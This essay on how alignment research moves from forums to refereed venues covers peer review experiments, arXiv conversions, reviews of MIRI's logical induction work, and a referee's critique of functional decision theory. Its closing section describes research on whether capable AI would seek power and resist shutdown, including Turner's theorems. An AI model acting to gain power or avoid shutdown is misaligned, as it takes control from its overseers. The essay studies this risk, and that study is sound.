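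Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, published by early June, about Abram Demski's "Learning Normativity". Demski's post is a research agenda on how a machine could learn norms when no feedback is fully trustworthy, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. Its main example is language, which people learn without a complete set of rules. Perret objected that language has no single ideal of correct use, since journalism and fiction, for instance, follow different norms. He also advised moving a technical section into a separate post for a different audience, and pointed out that the agenda contained no argument that its requirements were critical for safety. Demski had made that argument in a later post.

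Both reports resemble academic referee reports in that they summarise the work, identify its assumptions and ask for specific improvements. But the reviewers had no power to reject a post or require changes. Neither review had to check a long proof, so the project never tested whether forum members could referee a theorem.

Shimi and colleagues gave no public reason for stopping. The work may have been too much for volunteers, because each review required three people to understand a post that might lie outside their specialities and brought them no credit that a university would recognise. Community members later nominated the first review itself in the LessWrong Review of 2021's posts, and *Highlights and Prizes* mentioned a possible retrospective prize of $400 to $1,000.

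### Using the yearly Review as peer review

*Review AI Alignment posts* proposed an easier substitute for a journal. It asked alignment researchers to review posts in the existing LessWrong Review, in the hope of learning what a proper review process should look like. Its author had hesitated to set up anything official because the field had so few shared standards.

Shah doubted that this would work. Shah thought much alignment writing was confused or stated points without arguing for them, and that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix this. Someone replied that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted the correction but still expected reviewers to miss most problems. Shah also predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing, whereas academic reviewers mostly examine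 the details.

Another participant thought that even this would be useful, because it would show which of the most popular posts were controversial. Shah answered that people in the field already knew. Insiders do, but a university committee doesn't, and it would learn more from a short signed objection beside a popular post than from the karma score.

Another problem is that the Review takes place a year or more after most posts appear, when others may already have built on a mistake. One participant thought it plausible that detailed criticism is more useful soon after publication than two years later.

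Seb Farquhar, another participant, listed reasons why alignment researchers avoided ordinary refereed venues. These venues are slow, with four months considered a good turnaround, and they have few reviewers who know alignment. Many reviews show little effort, and researchers who never learned to write a machine-learning paper tend to have a bad first experience. Farquhar still thought that feedback from friends and forum readers was not enough. Criticism from people with different assumptions is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to give, so researchers probably seek too little of it. Farquhar was considering a journal with paid reviewers. The founders of such a journal, announced in 2026, write in *An alignment journal coming soon* that forums avoid the delays of academic publishing but generally lack "quality certification and institutional legitimacy".

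### Whether to leave the forum

In March 2023, the machine-learning academic David Krueger argued for refereed publication, telling safety researchers outside academia to publish or perish. He said he had urged several of them to write up their work for machine-learning venues, and they answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they did not know how to write such papers and had no time to learn.

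Krueger concluded that funders might have to make money conditional on work that outsiders could assess, and suspected that staying on the forum also sheltered authors from competition. Readers disputed the claim about competition, since anyone can open a link to a post. One reader thought forum authors were more exposed to competition than others, because somebody could develop their ideas in a paper and get the citations.

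Manheim supported Krueger, arguing that most of the benefit of a publication goes to people other than its author, so authors who consider only their own effort and rewards will publish too little. Manheim also thought that many forum posts were less clear than they should be, and that writing them well from the start would make it much less work to turn them into papers. Authors could easily believe they were making progress when a referee would quickly show that their work duplicated research they had never heard of or was not thought through. Those who never wrote a refereed paper would also never learn how, which would make it harder to move into academia later.

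Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment and neuroscience, had published no refereed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work and did not intend to. Byrnes divided a researcher's time among working things out, explaining them to people worried about catastrophic AI, and explaining them to machine-learning researchers. For some projects, Byrnes argued, aiming at a conference could halve progress on the first two, or reduce it further if it changed which problem the researcher chose. A blog post without forum jargon could reach machine-learning readers with a fraction of the effort.

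Byrnes also distinguished actual progress from visible signs of progress. People already get grants, jobs and status for the signs, so they have every reason to produce them, and a funder who insisted on papers would strengthen that incentive. To reach academics, Byrnes wrote posts for neuroscientists, emailed them questions about their papers and asked them to comment on drafts. Byrnes was confident that many more of them knew the work than if those hours had been spent on refereed papers.

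Nobody in the exchange had figures, and Byrnes's experience may not generalise. Manheim noted that Byrnes was unusually active in contacting people and already had a PhD, whereas a beginner without one would find it hard to be taken seriously. The two were also answering somewhat different questions. Byrnes was mainly asking how to make and spread progress on alignment, and may well be right that forum posts are faster for some people. But if jobs depend on visible signs of progress, as Byrnes argued, an author who wants a university job has to produce those signs.

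Koen Holtman, another alignment researcher, had a different complaint about the forum. In Holtman's experience, its discussions rewarded criticizing someone else's approach more than developing a useful one. Holtman therefore treated arXiv as the main place to publish and cross-posted the constructive work to the forum. Byrnes and Manheim also saw merit in arXiv, because a preprint looks like a paper, is easy to cite and takes much less time than refereeing.

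### Turning a post into a preprint

Jan Brauner made the fullest case for posting to arXiv in August 2022, arguing that many forum posts should also appear there, though most should not. Google Scholar would then index them and count their citations, and people outside the alignment community would come across them through arXiv's newsletters and search tools. Brauner also thought that a preprint would establish credit for the work more firmly. Researchers would be more willing to cite it in conference papers, because an arXiv reference looks more credible to reviewers than a forum link.

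Brauner estimated that submission would take less than an hour in the easiest cases. David Holmes, who already had 28 papers on arXiv, none in computer science, needed about 15 minutes. But Holmes was submitting finished academic papers, while a forum post usually needs an abstract, proper references and LaTeX formatting first. A first-time author may also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, although in 2022 an academic email address was sometimes enough.

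Dan Hendrycks, whose group had put many safety papers on arXiv, suggested that work that took less than about 300 hours probably did not belong there. He recommended using the standard format of a large machine-learning conference and submitting conceptual papers to arXiv's computers and society section and technical ones to its machine learning section. Moderators might still reject a carefully formatted paper, and had told some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of an undergraduate team project.

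Authors who had tried it reported very different results.

| Forum work | What the conversion took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it | About 100 hours, including new material by Manheim | On arXiv; 7 citations in the first year and 50 more by August 2022 |
| Issa Rice's post on why people work on agent foundations | 89 hours by Rice and 20 to 60 by Manheim, after fewer than 20 on the post itself | On arXiv; no citations found after about a year |
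| A series modelling the risks of transformative AI | A few dozen hours of paid editing, for about $2,000 | On arXiv; no citations found after about a year |
| Neel Nanda's study of "grokking", a network's sudden shift from memorising to generalising | A plain PDF, then a LaTeX version for about $200 | Rejected both times |
| Byrnes's introduction to the safety of brain-like AI | A hired helper to write conversion scripts | Rejected; Byrnes put it on OSF, another repository |

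The rejections have no obvious link to quality. An arXiv moderator reportedly thought well of Nanda's study, and several readers blamed the formatting until the LaTeX version was rejected too. Byrnes could only guess whether the layout, the casual tone or the unusual mix of subjects was the problem. One commenter accused moderators of disliking independent researchers, but Manheim had posted papers without an affiliation and had no trouble.

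Manheim considered much of the added work worthwhile because the figures, references and extra explanation improved the papers, but saw no such benefit in adopting a scholarly style or struggling with LaTeX margins. In Rice's case, if the whole conversion took between 109 and 149 hours, it took at least five times as long as writing the original post.

Moving a post to arXiv lets a candidate list it on a CV in a form that mathematicians and computer scientists see every day, instead of as a link to an unfamiliar site. It also lets the candidate show academic citations, such as the 57 for the paper on Goodhart's law. Some departments will look at those citations, although the American Mathematical Society advises against using such counts in hiring. The preprint gives no more assurance than the post that a theorem is correct, unless preparing it led the author or an outside reader to find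 a mistake.

### How arXiv has tightened its rules

arXiv has become less accessible for conceptual work since Brauner wrote. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles and position papers in computer science must first pass peer review elsewhere. The Decoder reports that arXiv did not regard this as a new rule, since it had never officially accepted such papers, though moderators used to let some in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology. arXiv may do the same in other subjects if AI-generated submissions flood them too.

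The effect on alignment theory depends on the kind of post. A theorem about learning, with its proof, is an ordinary research paper. A long argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous, or an agenda like Demski's, could easily count as a position paper, and a summary of other people's research could count as a review. Brauner had recommended arXiv as a way to gain academic readers without getting through a conference. Such pieces now have to get through one before they can go on arXiv, or go to a repository such as OSF instead.

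In October 2026, arXiv also limited authors to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. It called the cap a stopgap in response to AI, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September. The cap will hardly affect a theorist who writes a few papers a year. It is a bigger obstacle to an idea that several of Brauner's readers had liked, of paying someone to convert the forum's best posts and submit them on their authors' behalf. Even before the cap, Holmes had thought that arXiv might dislike an account that did this, and such an account could now submit only 24 papers a year.

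AI systems can do much of the formatting that took up Rice's and Manheim's time, but authors who submit unchecked AI output can now lose access to arXiv for a year (CERN Courier, 2026). The evidence can be an invented reference or an instruction that the model left in the text. A forum author who asks an AI system to supply a post's missing references should therefore look up every one before submitting.

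## How academics judged logical induction and functional decision theory

Referees' reports are normally confidential, but some are public for two lines of work at MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, commissioned academics to review several MIRI papers. Two of these papers led to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published a referee's objections to a paper on functional decision theory, a theory of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice.

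### What logical induction requires

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of \(\pi\) is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not computed the digit would more sensibly assign the claim a probability of 10%.

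*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and three co-authors at MIRI, treats probabilities as prices. On day \(n\) the reasoner sets a price \(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)\) between 0 and 1 for a share in a statement \(\phi\), and will buy or sell at that price. The share pays $1 if \(\phi\) is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. A trader is a strategy that buys and sells shares in response to each day's prices.

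Let \(V_n\) be the set of values that a trader's cash and shares could have on day \(n\), given what the theorem prover has established by then. The trader exploits the market if

\[
\inf_n \min V_n > -\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_n \max V_n = \infty ,
\]

which means that its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay above some fixed floor. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. "Efficiently computable" means that the time needed to work out day \(n\)'s trades grows no faster than some fixed power of \(n\).

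Suppose the reasoner charges 50 cents for every claim of the form "the \(n\)th digit of \(\pi\) is a 7". A trader can sell one share, wait until the theorem prover has worked out that digit, and then sell a share in a later one. It collects 50 cents each time and pays out $1 on about one digit in ten, so it makes an average of 40 cents per bet. After 1,000 bets it is about $400 ahead, and it never has much at risk because only one bet is open at a time. If the price is 5 cents, a trader can profit by buying instead. Unless there is a fast way to predict the digits, the reasoner can stop losing money only by moving its prices towards 10 cents, even if nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are 7s. If there is a fast way, its prices must come to reflect that too.

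The same reasoning shows that the price of any single statement eventually settles. If it swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

The paper's main theorem is that for any theorem prover, some program meets the criterion. According to a summary by Oscar Cunningham, a commenter on a mathematics blog, the program combines all the efficient traders into one "trading firm" and each day finds prices at which the firm would not buy or sell anything. Such prices exist by a fixed-point theorem, because the rules require traders to respond continuously to prices. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), called the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)". The criterion concerns only the long run, so it does not limit how bad the prices can be on any particular day.

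### From forum posts to a fifteen-page conference paper

Garrabrant worked out the ideas that led to logical induction partly in posts on the Agent Foundations Forum, the Alignment Forum's predecessor. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (April 2016) announced two papers that each solved part of the problem of logical uncertainty, and it refers readers to those posts for a record of how the results developed. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method that respects logical relations between statements, so that claims known to exclude one another never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a method that learns from observed frequencies, such as how often a digit turns up. The simple ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and logical induction came from the attempt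 to reconcile them.

MIRI circulated a draft of a short version of "Logical Induction" in August 2016. On 12 September it put the full paper on arXiv and issued the short version as a technical report. The authors revised the arXiv paper three times, most recently in December 2017.

Mathematicians and philosophers began discussing *Logical Induction* almost at once. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explained the paper on the mathematics blog where Cunningham commented, and hoped it would get more attention from mathematicians. David Corfield, who had written a book on the philosophy of mathematics, was less satisfied. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that its algorithm cannot be aimed at a particular conjecture, and Corfield thought the paper also seemed to say little about analogies with other fields, which often give mathematicians confidence in a conjecture.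 Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor would learn from any analogy that appears as a correlation between two lists of statements, if a fast program can write out both lists. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies take that form, and Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was doubtful.

This exchange took two days. It tested the paper's interpretation well, but nobody in it reported checking the proofs.

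A refereed version followed in 2017, when MIRI presented the work at the sixteenth conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK). The bibliography DBLP lists it under the new title, on pages 221 to 235 of the proceedings. In this version, Garrabrant and colleagues state the definitions and main theorems but leave out the proofs for lack of space and refer readers to the arXiv paper. The TARK referees therefore judged the result worth presenting. They may also have read the longer paper, but acceptance is weak evidence that they did.

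The full paper on logical induction appears to have no journal version. In the autumn of 2016, a reader of the EA Forum asked whether the result would be published or presented at a conference, and a MIRI staff member answered that it was "being submitted to journals". MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of papers that changed after their first release, records a journal publication for another paper but only arXiv versions for this one. MIRI describes the list as incomplete, so a journal version could still exist. The only archival version appears to be a fifteen-page paper whose proofs are elsewhere.

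### The 2016 reviews

Before deciding on a grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano, also reviewed papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

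No outside academic reviewed logical induction, the fifth result. MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential for the time being, so only Dewey and Christiano heard it presented and wrote reviews. The academics reviewed the other four results, including the two papers that logical induction grew out of.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reports on the three finished papers. The reviewers answered questions about novelty, technical quality, significance and clarity in prose and gave no scores. The form also included a question about how long someone else would need to get similar results. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts before the reviews began.

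| Paper | What reviewers thought | Effort to reproduce it, according to external reviewers | Soares's forecast for external reviews (good / meh / bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", on software that reasons about its own proofs | An important milestone, exceptionally well written | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would need well under a year | 10% / 65% / 25% |
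| "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft | Very mixed | Not public | 25% / 35% / 40% |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Sound, but not very interesting | No estimate | 20% / 60% / 20% |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | Gaps in the main proof, according to one reviewer; adds "very little", according to the other | A couple of weeks for an expert, and longer to write up properly; a day or two for a good graduate student | 8% / 57% / 35% |

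One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason to care about the particular properties the authors had chosen. The reviewer noted that the algorithm took double-exponential time, which the paper did not discuss, and that a user could not tell how far an early estimate was from the final one. After glancing at a few other MIRI papers, the reviewer wrote that the authors were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but warned readers to give this opinion very little weight. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not.

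The most serious report was on "Asymptotic Convergence". The reviewer identified specific faults in the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depended, and concluded that "the validity of the results cannot be established", although the proof could probably be repaired. One step, for example, treated a random quantity as fixed inside a probability bound. The paper had been on arXiv for months, and Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. The commissioned expert went through the argument line by line, which neither publication on arXiv nor a reader's vote guarantees.

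Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the paper on HOL. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Most of them also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would do much to make advanced AI safe, especially if such AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered granting $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 for one year.

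This was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI 2016). Open Philanthropy explained that it was uncertain of its own assessment, wanted to support unusual approaches, and valued MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem. It also felt that MIRI's staff deserved something for the time they spent on the review. None of these reasons would help in an academic promotion case, where a committee has to judge the research itself.

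### How MIRI answered

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples and that neither it nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was especially compelling alone. MIRI was interested instead in the mismatch between the two methods.

Soares conceded that the faulty proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications that supported two of the steps the reviewer had questioned, and MIRI updated the arXiv version. Soares did not discuss the random quantity in his reply, but the reviewer had already suggested a remedy for it. He rejected the reviewer's suggestion that a standard forecasting algorithm might do as well, pointing to an example in the paper designed to make that algorithm fail.

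Other disagreements were about what counts as progress. Soares thought complaints about running time missed the purpose of the work, because even a doubly exponential algorithm was an advance on the best existing theories of ideal inductive reasoning, which could not be computed at all. He also thought MIRI could contribute most by asking questions that did not suit established methods, and said such questions were often "an awkward fit for academia".

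Soares made a stronger argument in the EA Forum discussion. He wrote that the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to prove the theorems once someone had formulated the two problems. That part was easy, and the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had taken less than a week. The impressive step was Garrabrant noticing that a good reasoner needs both abilities and that the obvious way of getting either one rules out the other. A reviewer looking back can estimate the difficulty of writing out a proof much more easily than the difficulty of having the idea.

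Logical induction gives this argument some support, since it came from combining two papers that the reviewers had found slight. But the reviewers had been asked about the papers themselves, and Soares accepted much of what they wrote. His forecasts were also only partly right. He correctly expected little enthusiasm for the two precursors, but he gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good external review, and it got the best one.

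A persistent critic in the same discussion thought that MIRI should have submitted the papers that were best by academic standards, and that if experts could appreciate the work only after long conversations with its authors, MIRI would seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares answered that there had been a misunderstanding about what the reviews were for. He said that MIRI had also offered a paper it thought would impress academics more, but that Open Philanthropy had left it out because the paper did not meet other criteria.

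### The grant of 2017 and what logical induction earned

The critic lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $1.25 million a year for three years, two and a half times the earlier rate.

A new "very positive review" of logical induction played a large part in this. It came from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an unusually strong endorsement. Its technical advisers remained sceptical on balance, but they now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial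 chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

The review worked much like an outside letter in a tenure case, in that a respected expert vouched for the work and people who could not easily judge it themselves changed their decision. But Open Philanthropy has not named the reviewer or published the review, so Garrabrant or a co-author could not put it in a tenure file. The money also went to MIRI as an institution.

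The individual authors' documented academic credit is the TARK paper, which a computer science department can recognise as a refereed conference publication. The University of Cambridge's *Logical Induction* advertises a 2018 seminar on the criterion, its construction and its possible use in alignment. Later work in learning theory, including infra-Bayesianism, took up related problems. None of these records shows a university appointing or promoting anyone because of logical induction.

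Participants had conflicting impressions of its effect on MIRI's reputation. An academic from outside AI and decision theory wrote in the EA Forum discussion that respect for MIRI was steadily rising in universities. The critic had already discounted the praise on blogs as coming from former MIRI staff and people close to MIRI, and believed that Yuan had once worked there.

MIRI had less reason than a university researcher to turn the long arXiv paper into a journal article. Its staff member argued in the same discussion that a nonprofit was useful partly because it could do work that "publish-or-perish incentives" discourage, and that MIRI would be better off at a university if it recreated those incentives. That makes sense for an employer that judges alignment research directly, but an author who later applies for a mathematics post still has to explain why the proofs of a well-known result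 never appeared in a journal.

### Functional decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should do when someone has already predicted its choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is in the closed box, and whatever that box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking it alone.

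*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) tells the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would have the best results. The predictor in effect computed the same function, so a different output would have meant a different prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth \(0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$990{,}000\) on average, while taking both is worth \(0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + \$1{,}000 = \$11{,}000\). Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore recommends taking one box.

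Evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act that would be the best news, also recommends taking one box here. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT does better than EDT in other problems, and in some of them better than causal decision theory too.

Yudkowsky and Soares posted *Functional Decision Theory* (FDT) on arXiv in October 2017 and submitted it to a philosophy journal. In the blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, a decision theorist, reports refereeing the paper and recommending that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions. The paper had already gone through one round of revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz normally keeps referee reports private but published the main points of this one to explain why FDT had trouble gaining acceptance among academic philosophers. Schwarz also argues in the post that FDT is wrong, but treats that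 as a separate question from whether the paper deserved publication.

### Schwarz's objections to the theory

Schwarz finds FDT's recommendations absurd in cases such as blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people's reactions threatens to reveal a victim's ruinous secret unless the victim pays $1. The victim will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding it "isn't on the table". Schwarz admits that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

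The main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. Once blackmailed, an agent who follows CDT pays $1 and escapes ruin, while an FDT agent refuses and is ruined. The FDT agent may still do better over a lifetime by being blackmailed less often. But even an engineer who wanted to build the most successful agent could not rely on FDT in every environment, because someone might punish agents for using it.

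In another of Schwarz's cases, FDT leads to a worse life. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT tells him to have children, even though his choice cannot affect whether he was born. A CDT agent in his position would not have children and would be happier.

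Schwarz offers another explanation of why refusing blackmail can look sensible. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather suffer than give in, and one who cared about others would cooperate with them. An engineer could get both behaviours by changing what the agent wants, without a new decision theory.

One reader objected that the cases in which FDT loses are either impossible or less likely than those in which it wins. Schwarz answered that the cases are all possible because they assume a fallible predictor, but agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. Schwarz thought it fairer to compare the theories over many decision problems, regardless of how the agents got into them, but could not prove that this was the right test.

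### Why the paper failed as a paper

Schwarz thinks a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. In Schwarz's judgment, FDT met only the first of these standards. Schwarz did not treat disagreement with the paper as a reason to reject it, writing, "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers".

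The paper is inconsistent about which question the agent should ask. Some passages have the agent ask what would happen if it took one box, while others have it ask what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. The answers can differ. If the closed box is empty, taking it alone would get the agent nothing, but if FDT had recommended taking one box, the predictor would probably have filled it. Schwarz suggested using the second question throughout, which would have removed several doubtful claims about the meaning of English conditionals.

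A harder problem to fix was that the second formulation asks the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. FDT is a fixed function, so if it outputs "one box", it is mathematically false that it outputs "both boxes". In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the closed box contains a million dollars and that it is empty. The authors acknowledged this as the theory's main open question, but Schwarz was worried that they had so little to suggest as an answer. This objection applies to the theory as well as to the paper, because without an answer FDT does not yet determine in general what an agent should do.

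MIRI hoped that its work on logical uncertainty would help here. In 2016 Soares argued that an agent reasoning about its own program needs to assign probabilities to statements such as "the function I'm computing outputs cooperate" and its counterpart for defecting, at least one of which must be false. Logical induction assigns probabilities to such statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It does not specify what would follow if a statement the agent knows to be false were true, so Schwarz's question remains unanswered.

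Several of Schwarz's complaints were about scholarship:

- The authors did not mention Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory or David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, although both resemble FDT and respond to similar problems.
- They argued against CDT mainly with a sketchy version of it and ignored nearly all of the detailed ones.
- They treated well-known puzzles as obvious failures of CDT and EDT, even though defenders of those theories had published replies.
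- They claimed that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives a decision rule from basic constraints on preference, could easily be adapted to FDT. Schwarz thought FDT violated the theorem's first conditions.

Schwarz also found the authors' claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem too vague. Supporters of CDT could reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot control. The only meaning of "fair" Schwarz could find that might make the claim true of many problems was one tailored to FDT.

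A specialist referee can catch missing references like these that forum readers may miss, since someone who has spent years discussing FDT on LessWrong may never have read Fisher or Gauthier. Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. Schwarz insisted that the paper was not rejected because its authors were outside academia. This is one referee's account, and the editors have not published theirs.

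### The version that reached a leading journal

Philosophers had already heard another case for FDT in March 2017, when Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein presented "Cheating Death in Damascus" at the Formal Epistemology Workshop. They edited it in November 2019 for *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most prestigious journals, with Levinstein now as first author. The journal published it in May 2020.

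*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) starts from a dispute that decision theorists already recognised. CDT and EDT each face counterexamples, and the paper adds new ones. In one, the best act is causally dominated, meaning that another act would do better whatever the facts outside the agent's control are. The paper then presents FDT as handling the counterexamples to both theories.

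The article shows that philosophy journals were willing to publish FDT. It does not show which change led to acceptance, because the two papers had different authors, arguments and referees, and went through different revisions. Schwarz's complaints suggest that a paper built around counterexamples might have been easier to publish because it could make a significant point within an existing debate before asking readers to accept the whole of FDT. The theory still relied on "subjunctive dependence", the relation between an agent's decision and everything else that computes the same function, so the article's acceptance did not mean that philosophers had settled the problem of impossible suppositions.

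Some later criticism by academics has appeared outside journals. The philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong, describing it as "sloppier than I'd usually aim for in a philosophy paper" and short of references. A colleague had suggested writing it as a quick way to understand the disagreement between academics and FDT's supporters. MacAskill could publish the objections without taking months to prepare an article, but a philosophy department would probably give little credit for either the post or a reply to it. Alignment researchers have since set up their own review process, which has led to the publication of a paper on updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT.

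The longer FDT paper seems to have remained a preprint. Schwarz still cited the arXiv version in 2022, in a list that otherwise consisted mostly of books and journal articles. Yudkowsky is not an author of the *Journal of Philosophy* article, so he has recognition from a specialist for the idea but no refereed publication of it. Levinstein and Soares can both list that article on a CV. It is worth more to Levinstein than to Soares, who works at MIRI, because one paper in such a journal can affect an appointment in Levinstein's field. The published records do not show whether it changed either author's career.

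## The power-seeking theorems, from forum posts to NeurIPS

Alexander Turner's theorems about power-seeking first appeared in forum posts in 2019. NeurIPS published them in 2021 and a sequel in 2022. Refereed papers were more directly useful to Turner than to MIRI's staff. He was a graduate student at Oregon State University, advised by Prasad Tadepalli, when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast in September 2021.

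The theorems concern an argument that alignment researchers had been making informally for a decade. In 2008 Steve Omohundro conjectured that very capable AI systems might try to gain power whatever their goals were, because power helps with almost any goal. For example, they might resist being shut down. In 2019 several well-known AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, debated this idea in public. Turner thought it should be possible to prove something about the conjecture.

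### Candy now or a choice later

Turner's *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019) explains the idea with a small game. The agent can eat candy, or it can wait and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Once it reaches one of these three endings, it stays there and collects that ending's reward at every later step.

Suppose the three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. An agent that cares mainly about the distant future wants the ending with the highest reward. Each ending has the same chance of being that one, and two of the three lie beyond waiting, so

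\[
P(\text{waiting is optimal}) = P\big(\max(r_{\text{chocolate}}, r_{\text{hug}}) > r_{\text{candy}}\big) = \tfrac{2}{3}.
\]

Waiting also has its own reward, which matters only to an impatient agent. An agent that looks just one step ahead compares that reward with candy's, and each is higher half the time.

Turner defines the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there on average, over many possible goals:

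\[
\text{power of } s \;=\; \underset{R \text{ drawn from } \mathcal D}{\text{average}}\left(V_R^{\max}(s) - R(s)\right)\times\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.
\]

Here \(R\) is a reward function drawn from the distribution \(\mathcal D\), and \(\gamma\), between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before. \(V_R^{\max}(s)\) is the largest weighted total reward the agent can get from state \(s\). The formula subtracts the current state's reward, which the agent gets whatever it does next, and the fraction at the end turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the candy state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only stay there and collect the candy's reward. The waiting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

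The probability of 2/3 does not depend on the uniform distribution. Any three different rewards, say 1, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the endings in six ways. The 9 goes to candy in two of them and to chocolate or the hug in the other four.

The effect gets stronger as the number of possible endings grows. In one tic-tac-toe position that Turner discusses, five moves end the game at once and a sixth can lead to five other final boards. If the rewards for final boards are random and the agent is patient, the sixth move is optimal for 50% of reward functions and each of the other five for 10%. By the same reasoning, if being switched off is one of a thousand final states, it is the best for only one reward function in a thousand.

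### The general theorem

The theorems apply to finite Markov decision processes. These have a finite number of states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent can see the whole state and follows an optimal policy, which gets it as much reward as possible from every state.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove several results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The broadest concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only how often they visit each state in the long run matters. Staying with the candy forever is one possible pattern of visits.

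Let \(A\) and \(B\) be two sets of patterns that the agent can reach. \(B\) contains a copy of \(A\) if exchanging the labels of some states turns \(A\) into part of \(B\). In the game, \(A\) is candy and \(B\) is chocolate and the hug, and exchanging candy with chocolate is enough. The theorem also requires that the patterns in \(A\) and \(B\) share no states with any other pattern that could be the single best one. Then

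\[
P_{\mathcal D}(B\text{ is optimal}) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; P_{\mathcal D}(A\text{ is optimal}).
\]

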